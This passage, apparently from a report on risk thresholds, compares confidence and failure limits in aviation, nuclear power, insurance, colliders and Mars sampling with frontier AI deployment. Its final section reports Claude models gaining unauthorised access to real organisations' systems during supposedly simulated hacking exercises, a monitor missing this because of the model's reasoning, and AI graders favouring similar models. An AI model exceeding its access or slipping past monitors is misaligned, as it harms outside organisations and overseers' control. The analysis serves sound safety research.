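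Some analysts had proposed formulas that gave each accident a weight based on its number of deaths. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued that no such formula could work, because an accident also provides information about future risks. A train crash that kills many people may not change anyone's view of how dangerous trains are. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had no immediate victims, but it did enormous damage to the nuclear industry because people took it as a sign that reactors were more dangerous than they had thought.

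Their alternative was to model what would follow from each kind of accident, which is much harder than counting deaths. Public alarm can exceed what an accident reveals, but an analyst can set the alarm aside and count only the evidence about future risk. For the office model, a misread invoice that shows a general inability to read dates matters far more than its $50 refund.

### What people choose in surveys

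Most surveys have found that people would rather accept the risk of one large accident than of many small ones. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show people accepting the more catastrophic risk, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. If most people had the opposite preference, a democratic government would have a reason to be catastrophe-averse even without a philosophical argument.

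Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, tested Keeney's conflict. They asked people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent one-in-100 chance of death for each member. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but the independent risks have a 26% chance of killing two or more people. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of their 53 participants chose the independent risks instead. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly. This suggests their participants were avoiding unfairness rather than preferring catastrophes.

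Other surveys were more directly about accidents. Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the number of accidents with one death or the number with 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large accidents would have saved more lives on average. Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

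Experts and officials may weigh large accidents differently from the public. Hubert and colleagues found strong catastrophe aversion among 22 senior French administrators, but these officials were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of other constraints on their work. In a Swedish survey on traffic safety, the public preferred to prevent frequent single deaths. About 40% of administrators preferred to prevent large accidents, another 40% preferred to prevent small ones, and the rest had no preference.

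Catastrophe aversion also seems to depend on the kind of hazard. Itaoka and colleagues found it when they asked about nuclear accidents. Rheinberger found the reverse for road accidents, and estimated that people weighed an accident by its number of deaths raised to the power of 0.84. If that formula held for very large accidents, one accident with 1,000 deaths would count as much as about 330 accidents with one death each. But Rheinberger's survey involved only a handful of deaths, so this is a long extrapolation.

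These surveys are weak evidence about how to treat AI catastrophes. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Small changes in wording can also reverse the majority's choice. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-third chance of saving everyone, but 78% chose the gamble when the same programmes were described in terms of deaths. People also struggle to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths, so their answers may reflect the limits of their imagination more than a considered view. Even so, the surveys make it hard for a regulator to justify catastrophe aversion by saying that the public wants it.

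### When doing nothing is also dangerous

A rule that allows action only at very high confidence can block every action. Roussos and colleagues warn that some decision rules would stop insurers from selling much of today's hurricane insurance if applied to very wide ranges. Hill answers the charge of excessive caution by arguing that the range narrows when little is at stake, so a person who refuses a billion-dollar bet can still accept a one-dollar bet. That doesn't help an AI developer whose decision always involves a possible catastrophe.

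The problem is worse when holding a model back is also dangerous. Suppose a model would speed up medical research but might contribute to a catastrophe that kills a million people. The developer's experts estimate the expected deaths per year from releasing the model and from holding it back.

| Confidence required | Expected deaths if released | Expected deaths if held back |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1 to 10 | 50 to 200 |
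| High | 0 to 1,000 | 0 to 2,000 |

At medium confidence, releasing the model is better throughout both ranges. At high confidence the ranges overlap, so a developer that acts only when one option is better throughout cannot choose. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, accepts that preferences become indeterminate when confidence falls short of what the stakes require, and suggests two ways to choose anyway. One is to rely only on beliefs that meet the required confidence, for instance by comparing worst cases. The other is to also use beliefs held with less confidence, which here would favour release.

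Comparing worst cases always produces an answer, but the answer depends on how the developer sets the stakes. In Hill's detailed model, each option has its own stakes. Releasing the AI model could kill a million people, so the developer judges release at high confidence, where the worst case is 1,000 expected deaths. Holding back has a much milder worst outcome, so medium confidence may seem enough, and at that level the worst case is 200. The developer therefore holds the AI model back. Hill also mentions setting the stakes by the worst outcome of any available option. Both options then need high confidence, and the developer releases the AI model because the worst case is 1,000 expected deaths for release and 2,000 for holding back. Holding back looked better under the first method only because medium confidence left out most of the uncertainty about how many deaths it would cause.

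A developer or regulator that wants 99.9% confidence that release is safe should examine the claim that waiting is safe just as carefully. Expected utility theory automatically treats both claims alike because it applies the same probabilities to every option, but it needs precise estimates that perhaps nobody has.

Irreversibility is still a reason to treat the two options differently. Hill notes that irreversible consequences raise the stakes. A developer that holds a model back can usually release it later, once it has better evidence, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. But waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Patients may die before a treatment arrives, and a competitor with weaker safeguards may release a similar model first.

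## What other industries require

Regulators of aircraft, reactors and insurers had to set standards for irreversible failures without an agreed philosophical theory. Those standards show what the regulators accepted, which may differ from what they should have accepted. Most set a stricter limit on failures that nothing can offset, but keep the required confidence level the same or leave it unstated.

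### Aircraft materials

Pieces of the same alloy differ slightly in strength, so aircraft designers use a "design value", a strength that nearly every piece will reach. American rules for large aircraft (eCFR, *§ 25.613 Material strength properties and material design values*) require 99% of pieces to be at least as strong as the design value if a single part carries the load and its failure would destroy the component's structural integrity. The requirement drops to 90% if other parts could safely take over the load. In both cases, the manufacturer must have 95% confidence that the required percentage is met.

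The permitted share of weak pieces is ten times smaller when no other part can take over. Suppose the strengths of a manufacturer's test pieces are normally distributed, with an average of 500 megapascals (MPa) and a standard deviation of 20 MPa.

| Requirement | Design value from 10 test pieces | Design value from 100 test pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of pieces, 95% confidence | 453 MPa | 469 MPa |
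| 99% of pieces, 95% confidence | 420 MPa | 446 MPa |
| 99% of pieces, 99% confidence (not in the rule) | 399 MPa | 443 MPa |

With 100 test pieces, the stricter limit lowers the design value by 23 MPa. Raising the confidence to 99% would lower it by only 3 MPa more, compared with 21 MPa if there were ten pieces. A fixed confidence level thus already leads to a lower design value when a manufacturer has little data. The manufacturer may also assume a higher strength if it tests a sample from each part before using the part, since it no longer has to infer that part's strength from other pieces.

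A weak piece doesn't necessarily break, because designers also have to allow for loads 1.5 times the largest they expect in service. The two limits are consistent if weaknesses are independent. If two parts share a load and each has a 10% chance of being weak, both are weak 1% of the time, which is the limit for a part that works alone. But one bad batch of metal could weaken both parts, which would raise that chance above 1%.

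### One failure in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures of aircraft systems, such as flight controls, by their worst effect and sets a failure limit for each class.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 | No calculation |
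| Major | Discomfort, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | Often a good service record or a qualitative assessment |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | about 1 in 10 million | Usually a detailed analysis |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion | Usually a detailed analysis, and no single failure may be the cause |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at roughly one per million flight hours and guessed that 10% of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Checking the total for every new aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of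 the limit, or one in a billion flight hours.

A limit on risk per hour still allows the total risk to grow as a fleet flies more hours. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the fleet flies 75 million hours. One type of catastrophic failure, exactly at its limit, then has about a 7% chance of happening at least once. If there really were 100 such types, all at the limit, the fleet should expect seven or eight catastrophic accidents. The FAA stresses that its figures are not targets for the accident rate, and it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

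Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours. Manufacturers instead combine the failure rates of separate parts, which are high enough to measure. The result is only as good as the assumption that the parts fail independently, which is one reason the ban on single failures matters so much. A manufacturer can't avoid the ban by calculating that a single failure is extremely improbable. The main exception is a failure that any experienced person would agree could not happen, and the manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue for that exception.

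The FAA also counts "any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent from each other" as one failure. The manufacturer therefore has to show that failures are independent, including that they don't stem from shared mistakes in specification, design or maintenance. By this standard, failures in a thousand copies of one AI model would count as one failure.

FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that the guidance accompanies, has separate restrictions for hidden faults. They apply when two failures together would cause a catastrophe and one of them could go unnoticed for more than one flight. In a worked example, an active failure has a probability of 2.5 in 10 million during a flight, and a hidden fault, which may last 1,000 hours before anyone finds it, has a probability of four in 1,000. The probability of both occurring together is one in a billion, but the design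 still doesn't meet the rule because the hidden fault's probability must be no more than one in 1,000.

The manufacturer must also assume that the hidden fault is already there and show that the remaining failure has a probability of at most about one in 100,000 per flight hour. Passengers then still have some protection if the manufacturer is wrong about how rare the hidden fault is. This is much like the fallback limit that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed for safety claims.

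The FAA acknowledges that failure data are rarely precise. It asks manufacturers to handle the uncertainty conservatively, rather than to reach a stated confidence level, and it accepts a calculated probability up to three times the limit for catastrophic failures. It also says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophe is sufficiently improbable, and a low calculated probability doesn't help if experience shows that the failure can happen. More severe failures require more evidence, so in practice regulators are probably more confident about catastrophic failures than about minor ones, though no one has to state how much more.

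### Reactor fuel and earthquakes

Nuclear engineers state their confidence explicitly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a "95/95" criterion, which requires 95% confidence that the hottest fuel rod has at least a 95% probability of staying properly cooled during normal operation and expected minor disturbances. The NRC also accepts 95/95 for showing that the fuel's metal casing would stay below about 1,200°C in a much worse event, in which a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water.

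Engineers can meet the second requirement by simulating the accident 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and checking that the hottest result is below the limit. The chance that all 59 results fall in the coolest 95% of possible outcomes is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the engineers can be just over 95% confident that the hottest result is at least as hot as 95% of possible outcomes. They would need 90 runs to raise the confidence to 99%, or 299 runs to be 95% confident that the hottest result is at least as hot as 99% of possible outcomes. None of these runs would reveal an error in the simulation program itself, so the 95% confidence figure does not account for such errors.

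The NRC uses the same pair of numbers for a common disturbance and for a rare accident. The accident standard is stricter than the 5% suggests, because the 5% applies only if the pipe breaks. If a break had a chance of one in 10,000 a year, the casing would exceed its limit about once in 200,000 years. Even then, a hotter casing doesn't by itself release radiation, since the reactor vessel and the containment building are still in the way. The NRC adopted 95% for pipe breaks largely because it was already standard for similar calculations, so the figure is weak evidence about the right level for anything else.

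For earthquakes, American engineers use a measure with the cumbersome name "high confidence of low probability of failure". It is the strength of shaking at which they are 95% confident that a part has at most a 5% chance of failing. The formula is

shaking level = median capacity × e^(−1.65 × (R + U))

The median capacity is the engineers' central estimate of the shaking that would break the part. R measures how much the outcome varies from one earthquake to another, and U measures how unsure the engineers are of the median. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright distinguished the same two kinds of uncertainty. With a median of 0.9 g (where g is the acceleration of gravity), R of 0.25 and U of 0.35, the result is 0.33 g.

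Averaged over both kinds of uncertainty, the chance of failure at 0.33 g is about 1%. Under the worst-case bound on doubt, it could be nearly 10%, because that bound assumes certain failure if the claim is false. The formula assumes that the true capacity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so the engineers have in effect specified how likely errors of each size are. That assumption is reasonable for steel and concrete that laboratories have shaken until they broke.

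The NRC expects a new plant design to withstand 1.67 times the shaking of its design earthquake by this measure. If the design earthquake is 0.3 g, the plant must reach 0.5 g, and a part with the uncertainties above would need a median capacity of about 1.35 g. The NRC adds caution by requiring the plant to withstand stronger shaking, and keeps the 95% confidence and 5% failure probability the same.

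### Accidents that kill many people

ONR, the British nuclear regulator, sets separate limits for accidents that would eventually kill 100 or more people. The total chance of such an accident at a site should be below one in 100,000 a year. If it is below one in 10 million a year, inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements. ONR traces the one in 100,000 figure to the 1990 report of the public inquiry into the Hinkley Point C power station. Analysts must count cancer deaths in Britain over the 100 years after the accident. ONR also uses the limit as a proxy for harms that are harder to add up, such as the cost of cleaning up contaminated land.

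Operators compare these limits with their best estimate of the risk, with no deliberate caution built in. ONR explains that its risk limits came from actual industrial data, and that only realistic estimates can fairly be compared with them. If the estimate is exactly at the limit and is as likely to be too low as too high, the operator can be only 50% confident that the site meets the limit. ONR is more cautious about the faults that designers specifically plan for. For those faults, analysts have to assume that someone stands at the most exposed spot throughout, in the worst weather. They can count on emergency measures only if those measures are very likely to happen. So the claim about the total risk of the worst accidents can carry less confidence than the claim about a lesser accident.

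One passage in ONR's 2026 draft principles raises the required confidence for releases of radioactivity so large that people would need protection without a limit in time or area, or so early that there would be no time to protect them. The operator must show that such a release is physically impossible or "extremely unlikely, with a high degree of confidence". For the second option, ONR expects evidence of very low frequencies, several layers of protection, and an argument that doesn't rest on probabilities alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used similar wording.

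This is the clearest precedent for asking for both a stricter limit and more confidence when a failure would be catastrophic, though it doesn't define how much confidence counts as high. The draft keeps the same limits for accidents with 100 or more deaths, but ONR (2026) plans to revise its risk framework after a government panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

Outside the nuclear industry, Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its chance is above one in 5,000 a year. Analysts usually extend this limit to other death tolls in proportion, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The Netherlands long required accidents at chemical plants and similar sites to be 100 times rarer if they killed ten times as many people.

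| Deaths in one accident, at least | British limit per year, extended in proportion | Dutch guide value per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

In the British column, deaths multiplied by frequency always come to 0.01 a year, so 1,000 deaths at once count the same as 1,000 separate deaths. In the Dutch column, the product falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001 a year as accidents get larger, which builds in catastrophe aversion. At 1,000 deaths, the Dutch value is 10,000 times stricter than the British one. Both countries are rich and have long experience with chemical plants, so the gap comes from their attitudes to large accidents rather than different evidence.

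Both rules have always allowed exceptions. Dutch authorities could approve a site above the guide value if they justified it, and ONR may let an old plant run above its limit temporarily if no reasonable improvement is available. Neither country sets a confidence level for these figures. An AI developer who applied the Dutch rule to a catastrophe with 1,000 deaths would tighten the annual limit from one in 10 million to one in a billion and could keep its confidence at 95%.

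### Capital for insurers and banks

Since 2016 the European Union's Solvency II rules have required insurers to hold enough capital to survive the coming year with a probability of 99.5%. Regulators call this a confidence level. This report calls it a failure limit, because it allows a 1-in-200 chance of failure in a year but does not specify how sure anyone must be that the calculation is right.

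The 99.5% applies equally to car accidents, which average out, and to storms, which don't. What changes is the amount of capital. An insurer first works out how much it needs for each type of risk and then combines the amounts with a formula that includes their correlation. Suppose it needs €100 million for falls in the financial markets and €100 million for property claims. If the two were independent, it would need about €141 million in total, and if they always struck together it would need €200 million. The standard formula sets their correlation at 0.25, which gives

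√(100² + 100² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 100) ≈ €158 million

So the insurer gets less credit for pooling when its risks share a cause, which is consistent with the mathematics of pooling. The allowed probability of failure stays at one in 200 a year. Among 100 independent insurers that just meet this standard, there is a 39% chance that at least one fails in a given year. Regulators can accept this risk because another company can take over an ordinary insurer's policies if it fails, and many countries have funds that pay some of the claims.

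The standard also doesn't measure how large the losses are in the worst 0.5% of outcomes. Two insurers can both pass even if, once in 200 years, one would fall €1 million short and the other €10 billion. The homeowner who looked only at 95% of outcomes refused fire insurance for the same reason.

Banking rules come closer to treating the two kinds of failure differently. Large banks that use their own models for credit risk must hold capital against a one-in-1,000 year (99.9% confidence) rather than a one-in-200 year (99.5%). The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, said in 2005 that it chose such a high level partly to protect against errors in the banks' estimates and models. The higher level only protects against moderate errors. If a model leaves out a whole type of loss, raising its confidence level from 99.5% to 99.9% may add little.

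The largest banks must hold extra capital because their failure could bring down others. In 2015 the US Federal Reserve based its surcharge on the idea that every bank should impose about the same expected harm on the financial system. If one bank's failure would do five times as much damage as another's, its chance of failing should be a fifth as large. This rule uses the expected-loss approach to limit each bank's chance of failing according to the harm its failure would do to others. It corrects for the fact that a bank's owners can lose only what they have invested.

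### Colliders

All of these standards concern things that regulators have seen fail. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York had to consider a failure with no precedent, the destruction of the Earth by its new particle collider. The most discussed scenario involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert any ordinary matter they touched into more of the same. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the danger. A separate group of three published its own assessment, and it included theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

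Both groups pointed out that fast particles from space have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The comparison is imperfect because beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave debris almost at rest, whereas debris on the Moon keeps moving at high speed and might break apart before doing any harm. The CERN theorists therefore considered collisions in open space, which could produce slow strangelets that drift into stars. If strangelets were dangerous, they could make stars explode more often than astronomers observe.

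In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent multiplied the resulting bounds by the number of people alive, then about six billion.

| Bound on the chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths that it fails to rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 million (main bound of the group with CERN theorists) | 120 |
| 1 in 100,000 (most cautious bound of the Brookhaven group) | 60,000 |

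No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 people. Kent calculated that ordinary radiation protection standards would limit the risk to about one in 10 billion a year, or 0.6 expected deaths a year, even if future generations counted for nothing. Spread over ten years of operation, the first bound in the table is 20 times this limit and the second is 10,000 times. Kent thought that aversion to catastrophe and concern for future people could justify a limit many orders of magnitude stricter.

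The physicists reasonably replied that the bounds were upper limits from astronomical data alone, and that the Brookhaven group relied mainly on theory, which it thought firmly excluded a catastrophe. Kent acknowledged this, and objected mainly to the suggestion that the astronomical bounds were reassuring enough by themselves. But if they aren't, the case for safety depends on confidence in the theory, and the Brookhaven group didn't quantify that confidence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg later analysed this situation, in which the chance that the argument is flawed can easily exceed the risk it implies. Brookhaven's management accepted the review, and the collider started up in 2000 without anyone having set an acceptable level of risk beforehand.

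CERN went through the same process for its Large Hadron Collider. Five physicists reported in 2008 that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's entire experimental programmes. By the usual rule for tests without a failure, that record alone would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a disaster is below about one in 33,000 per programme. The record is also flawed as evidence because people could compile it only if none of those collisions had destroyed the Earth.

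The group therefore also used evidence that doesn't depend on our survival. Some white dwarfs and neutron stars have lasted for billions of years, even though they are dense enough to stop the tiny black holes that people feared. The group concluded that there was no basis for concern. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's governing council endorsed the report, but neither the group nor the committee gave a numerical confidence level.

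Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom gave a confidence level in a short 2005 paper in *Nature* on natural catastrophes that destroy planets. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, before a catastrophe had time to strike. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they calculated with 99.9% confidence that these catastrophes strike a planet less than once in a billion years. The 99.9% is a statistical confidence level that assumes their model of planet formation is correct, so it overstates how sure a reader should be of the conclusion.

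### Samples from Mars

Space agencies have no similar record for planning to bring rocks back from Mars. Life there seems unlikely, and life that could harm anything on Earth seems even less likely, but no one can estimate either probability well. Planners therefore limit the chance of releasing unsterilised material, which engineers can calculate. In 2012 an expert group of the European Science Foundation recommended to the European Space Agency that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle of 0.01 micrometres or more be below one in a million.

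Earlier planning had used the same one-in-a-million probability for particles of 0.2 micrometres or more. Biologists had since found smaller microbes, and even smaller particles that carry genes between microbes. The group was no longer sure what form the danger would take, so it widened the definition of failure by making the permitted particle 20 times smaller, and did not change the probability. A developer can also widen its definition of failure by setting its limit on, say, the theft of a dangerous model rather than on an attack that uses it.

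The one-in-a-million figure covers the whole mission and has no required confidence level. Because it applies to a release rather than to harm, the chance of harm should be much smaller, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. But the expected loss could still be large if the harm were global, and nobody can calculate it. The space agencies accepted the figure as a design goal, and the people who would bear the risk had no direct say in that decision.

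Some scientists think the precautions for bringing back Mars samples are excessive, since pieces of Mars have been landing on Earth as meteorites for billions of years. Like the cosmic-ray argument, this one is weakened by differences between the natural events and the planned one. Most meteorites spend a very long time in space, where radiation would kill almost anything, while a spacecraft would deliver fresh samples in a sealed container.

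A shared cause can make a system and its backup fail together. In 2004 NASA's Genesis capsule, which was returning particles from the solar wind, hit the Utah desert at about 300 km/h because its parachutes never opened. The design placed the sensors that should have triggered them upside down, including the backups. Genesis carried nothing that could have been alive. Designers of a capsule for Mars samples have since planned to omit the parachute and build the capsule to survive the impact.

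### What the standards rest on

The standards in routine use were developed from failure data. The British regulators who worked on Concorde started from a known accident rate, materials engineers can pull test pieces until they break, and insurers have decades of claims. With such data, 95% confidence can be enough, but it may not be enough where errors stay hidden.

Even with data, industries have sometimes stated limits that were too optimistic. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, and five had suffered a core meltdown: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The rate was about one per 3,000 reactor-years, whereas the American goal is less than one per 10,000. The comparison is rough, since designs differ and three of the five failed in the same tsunami. But operators had not planned for a tsunami of that size, and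 their calculations for individual reactors did little to estimate the risk of losing several at once.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, also showed that failure limits don't protect against putting a failure in the wrong class. A flight-control function could push the nose down on the basis of a single faulty sensor. Boeing had classified the function's unintended operation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would react quickly, so the ban on single failures didn't apply. After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document their assumptions about failures and pilots' reaction times more clearly, and the FAA included this in its 2024 guidance.

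The physicists who reviewed collider safety had no failure data, but they had physics that thousands of experiments had confirmed and a natural record of similar collisions over billions of years. Frontier AI developers have no well-tested theory that predicts what a new model will do, and no comparable natural record. The collider reviews therefore can't justify a developer in relying on an expert argument without stating a confidence level for it. Even the physicists may not have been justified in leaving out that number, which their critics were asking for.

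Several researchers have nonetheless looked to these industries for limits on AI risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the aviation and British nuclear figures, but think that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. An AI developer that adopted aviation's limit of one in a billion would have no measured failure rates for separate parts to show that it met the limit, and little evidence that its safeguards fail independently.

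## How often AI systems fail, and whether they fail together

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI models fail and whether different models fail on the same tasks. Most of this work covers failures that happen often enough to count or that a tester can provoke. It is therefore better evidence about routine errors, such as mistakes with refunds, than about catastrophic failures.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

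If a model gives no harmful answers to a thousand test requests, a developer can be 95% confident only that its rate of harmful answers is below about one in 330, and the most popular models handle billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it has refused 100 times may still get a harmful answer on the next try. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each request, which they call the elicitation probability, so that a developer can see how close each refused request came to getting one.

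Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. The method estimates how extreme they will be in four steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
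3. Fit a straight line through the ten points. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, predicts a straight line under fairly general conditions.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one request in 100,000.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests each have an elicitation probability of at least one in 10⁹, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in 10⁶. The exponent falls by a third, from 9 to 6, and the straight line implies that it falls by another third with each further factor of ten. The riskiest request in 10,000 should then produce a harmful answer about once in 10⁴ tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 460. A developer that tried each of 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no harmful answers.

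Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the riskiest request's chance of producing one specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

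A developer could multiply each forecast by ten as a safety margin. On these results, it could be sure that the margin would be large enough at least 72% of the time, but not that it would be large enough 95% of the time. Some misses were also very large, since the average error was a factor of about 50. The method did much better in a smaller experiment that counted any useful instructions rather than one exact answer, with an average error of a factor of about 1.5.

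The longest of these forecasts covered 900 times as many requests as the test. A forecast from 1,000 test tasks to a year of the office model's work would need to cover 365,000 times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at such scales, but they couldn't check, because generating the true answer would cost too much. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, but real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

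### Four incidents and several failure rates

Developers can also search their records for past failures. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, and Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built it had left it connected to the internet. Willison (2026) quotes the exact count of these runs, six out of 141,006.

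That search had missed some of the records. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, found another set in which the model had internet access, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which a Claude model then reviewed. Anthropic reported in September that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

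The failure rate depends heavily on what the incidents are divided by.

| What is counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three incidents | 141,006 runs in the first search | 1 in 47,000 |
| Four incidents | 481 million transcripts in the wider search | 1 in 120 million |
| Harmful actions by Claude Mythos 5 | Runs of a simulated copy of its incident | about 4 in 5 |
| Harmful actions by two newer models | Runs of the same simulation | about 3 in 10 |

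The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, mainly because the wider search added millions of transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to attack anyone. The second rate would poorly predict what happens in the next hacking exercise with an open connection. The simulation is more relevant to such an exercise, but the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently in a real case.

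The number of incidents found also depends on what the search can detect. Finding all four known incidents again is reassuring, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would do so 5% of the time. The four may also be unusually easy to find, since they happened in similar exercises. Anthropic separately tested a monitor it uses to review its models' activity and found that the monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Because the model's written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

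Even if a perfect search of 481 million independent transcripts found nothing worse than these four incidents, it would show with 95% confidence only that worse incidents occur in fewer than about one in 160 million transcripts. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day could still cause about two worse incidents a year. The transcripts are also not independent. All four incidents happened in exercises from the same outside company. They involved seven runs, four of which attacked the same target, and all seven shared one cause, a mistaken assumption about internet access.

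The incidents also went unnoticed for months, unlike a wrong refund estimate. Anthropic did not learn of the January one until August. Anthropic's pre-release tests had shown no sign of misbehaviour this severe, because none combined an impossible task with conflicting evidence about whether the surroundings were real.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A developer that uses models from several companies, or has one model check another, needs them to make different mistakes.

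*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to two large sets of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

| Models compared | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
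| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline for comparison because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. More worryingly, Kim and colleagues found that accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones did, even after accounting for which company made each model. Models from the same company agreed only two to seven percentage points more often, so switching suppliers may not add much variety.

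Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so the figure doesn't measure mistakes alone.

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

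similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each get 90% of ten-option questions right and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 81% of the questions. If they agree on 90% instead, their similarity score is about 0.47. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

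This matters for safety because developers increasingly use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and each grader gave higher marks to models that resembled it. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. The bias remained after they accounted for each graded model's accuracy, so a checker with this bias is most likely to miss the mistakes it would make itself.

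Studies from 2026 mostly suggest that AI models tend to fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions about real events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because every forecaster's error depends partly on the same outcomes. For example, two forecasters who give every event a 50% chance will have perfectly correlated errors.

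However, some evidence suggests that being accurate doesn't always make models alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, while the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. The low correlation comes from one pair of models on a small set of tasks.

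Comparing models in pairs can also miss how often they all fail together. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and any two of them fail together on a quarter, as they would if their failures were independent. These figures are consistent with all three failing together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. A developer that relies on three safeguards needs to know how often all three fail at once, which it can find only by testing them together.

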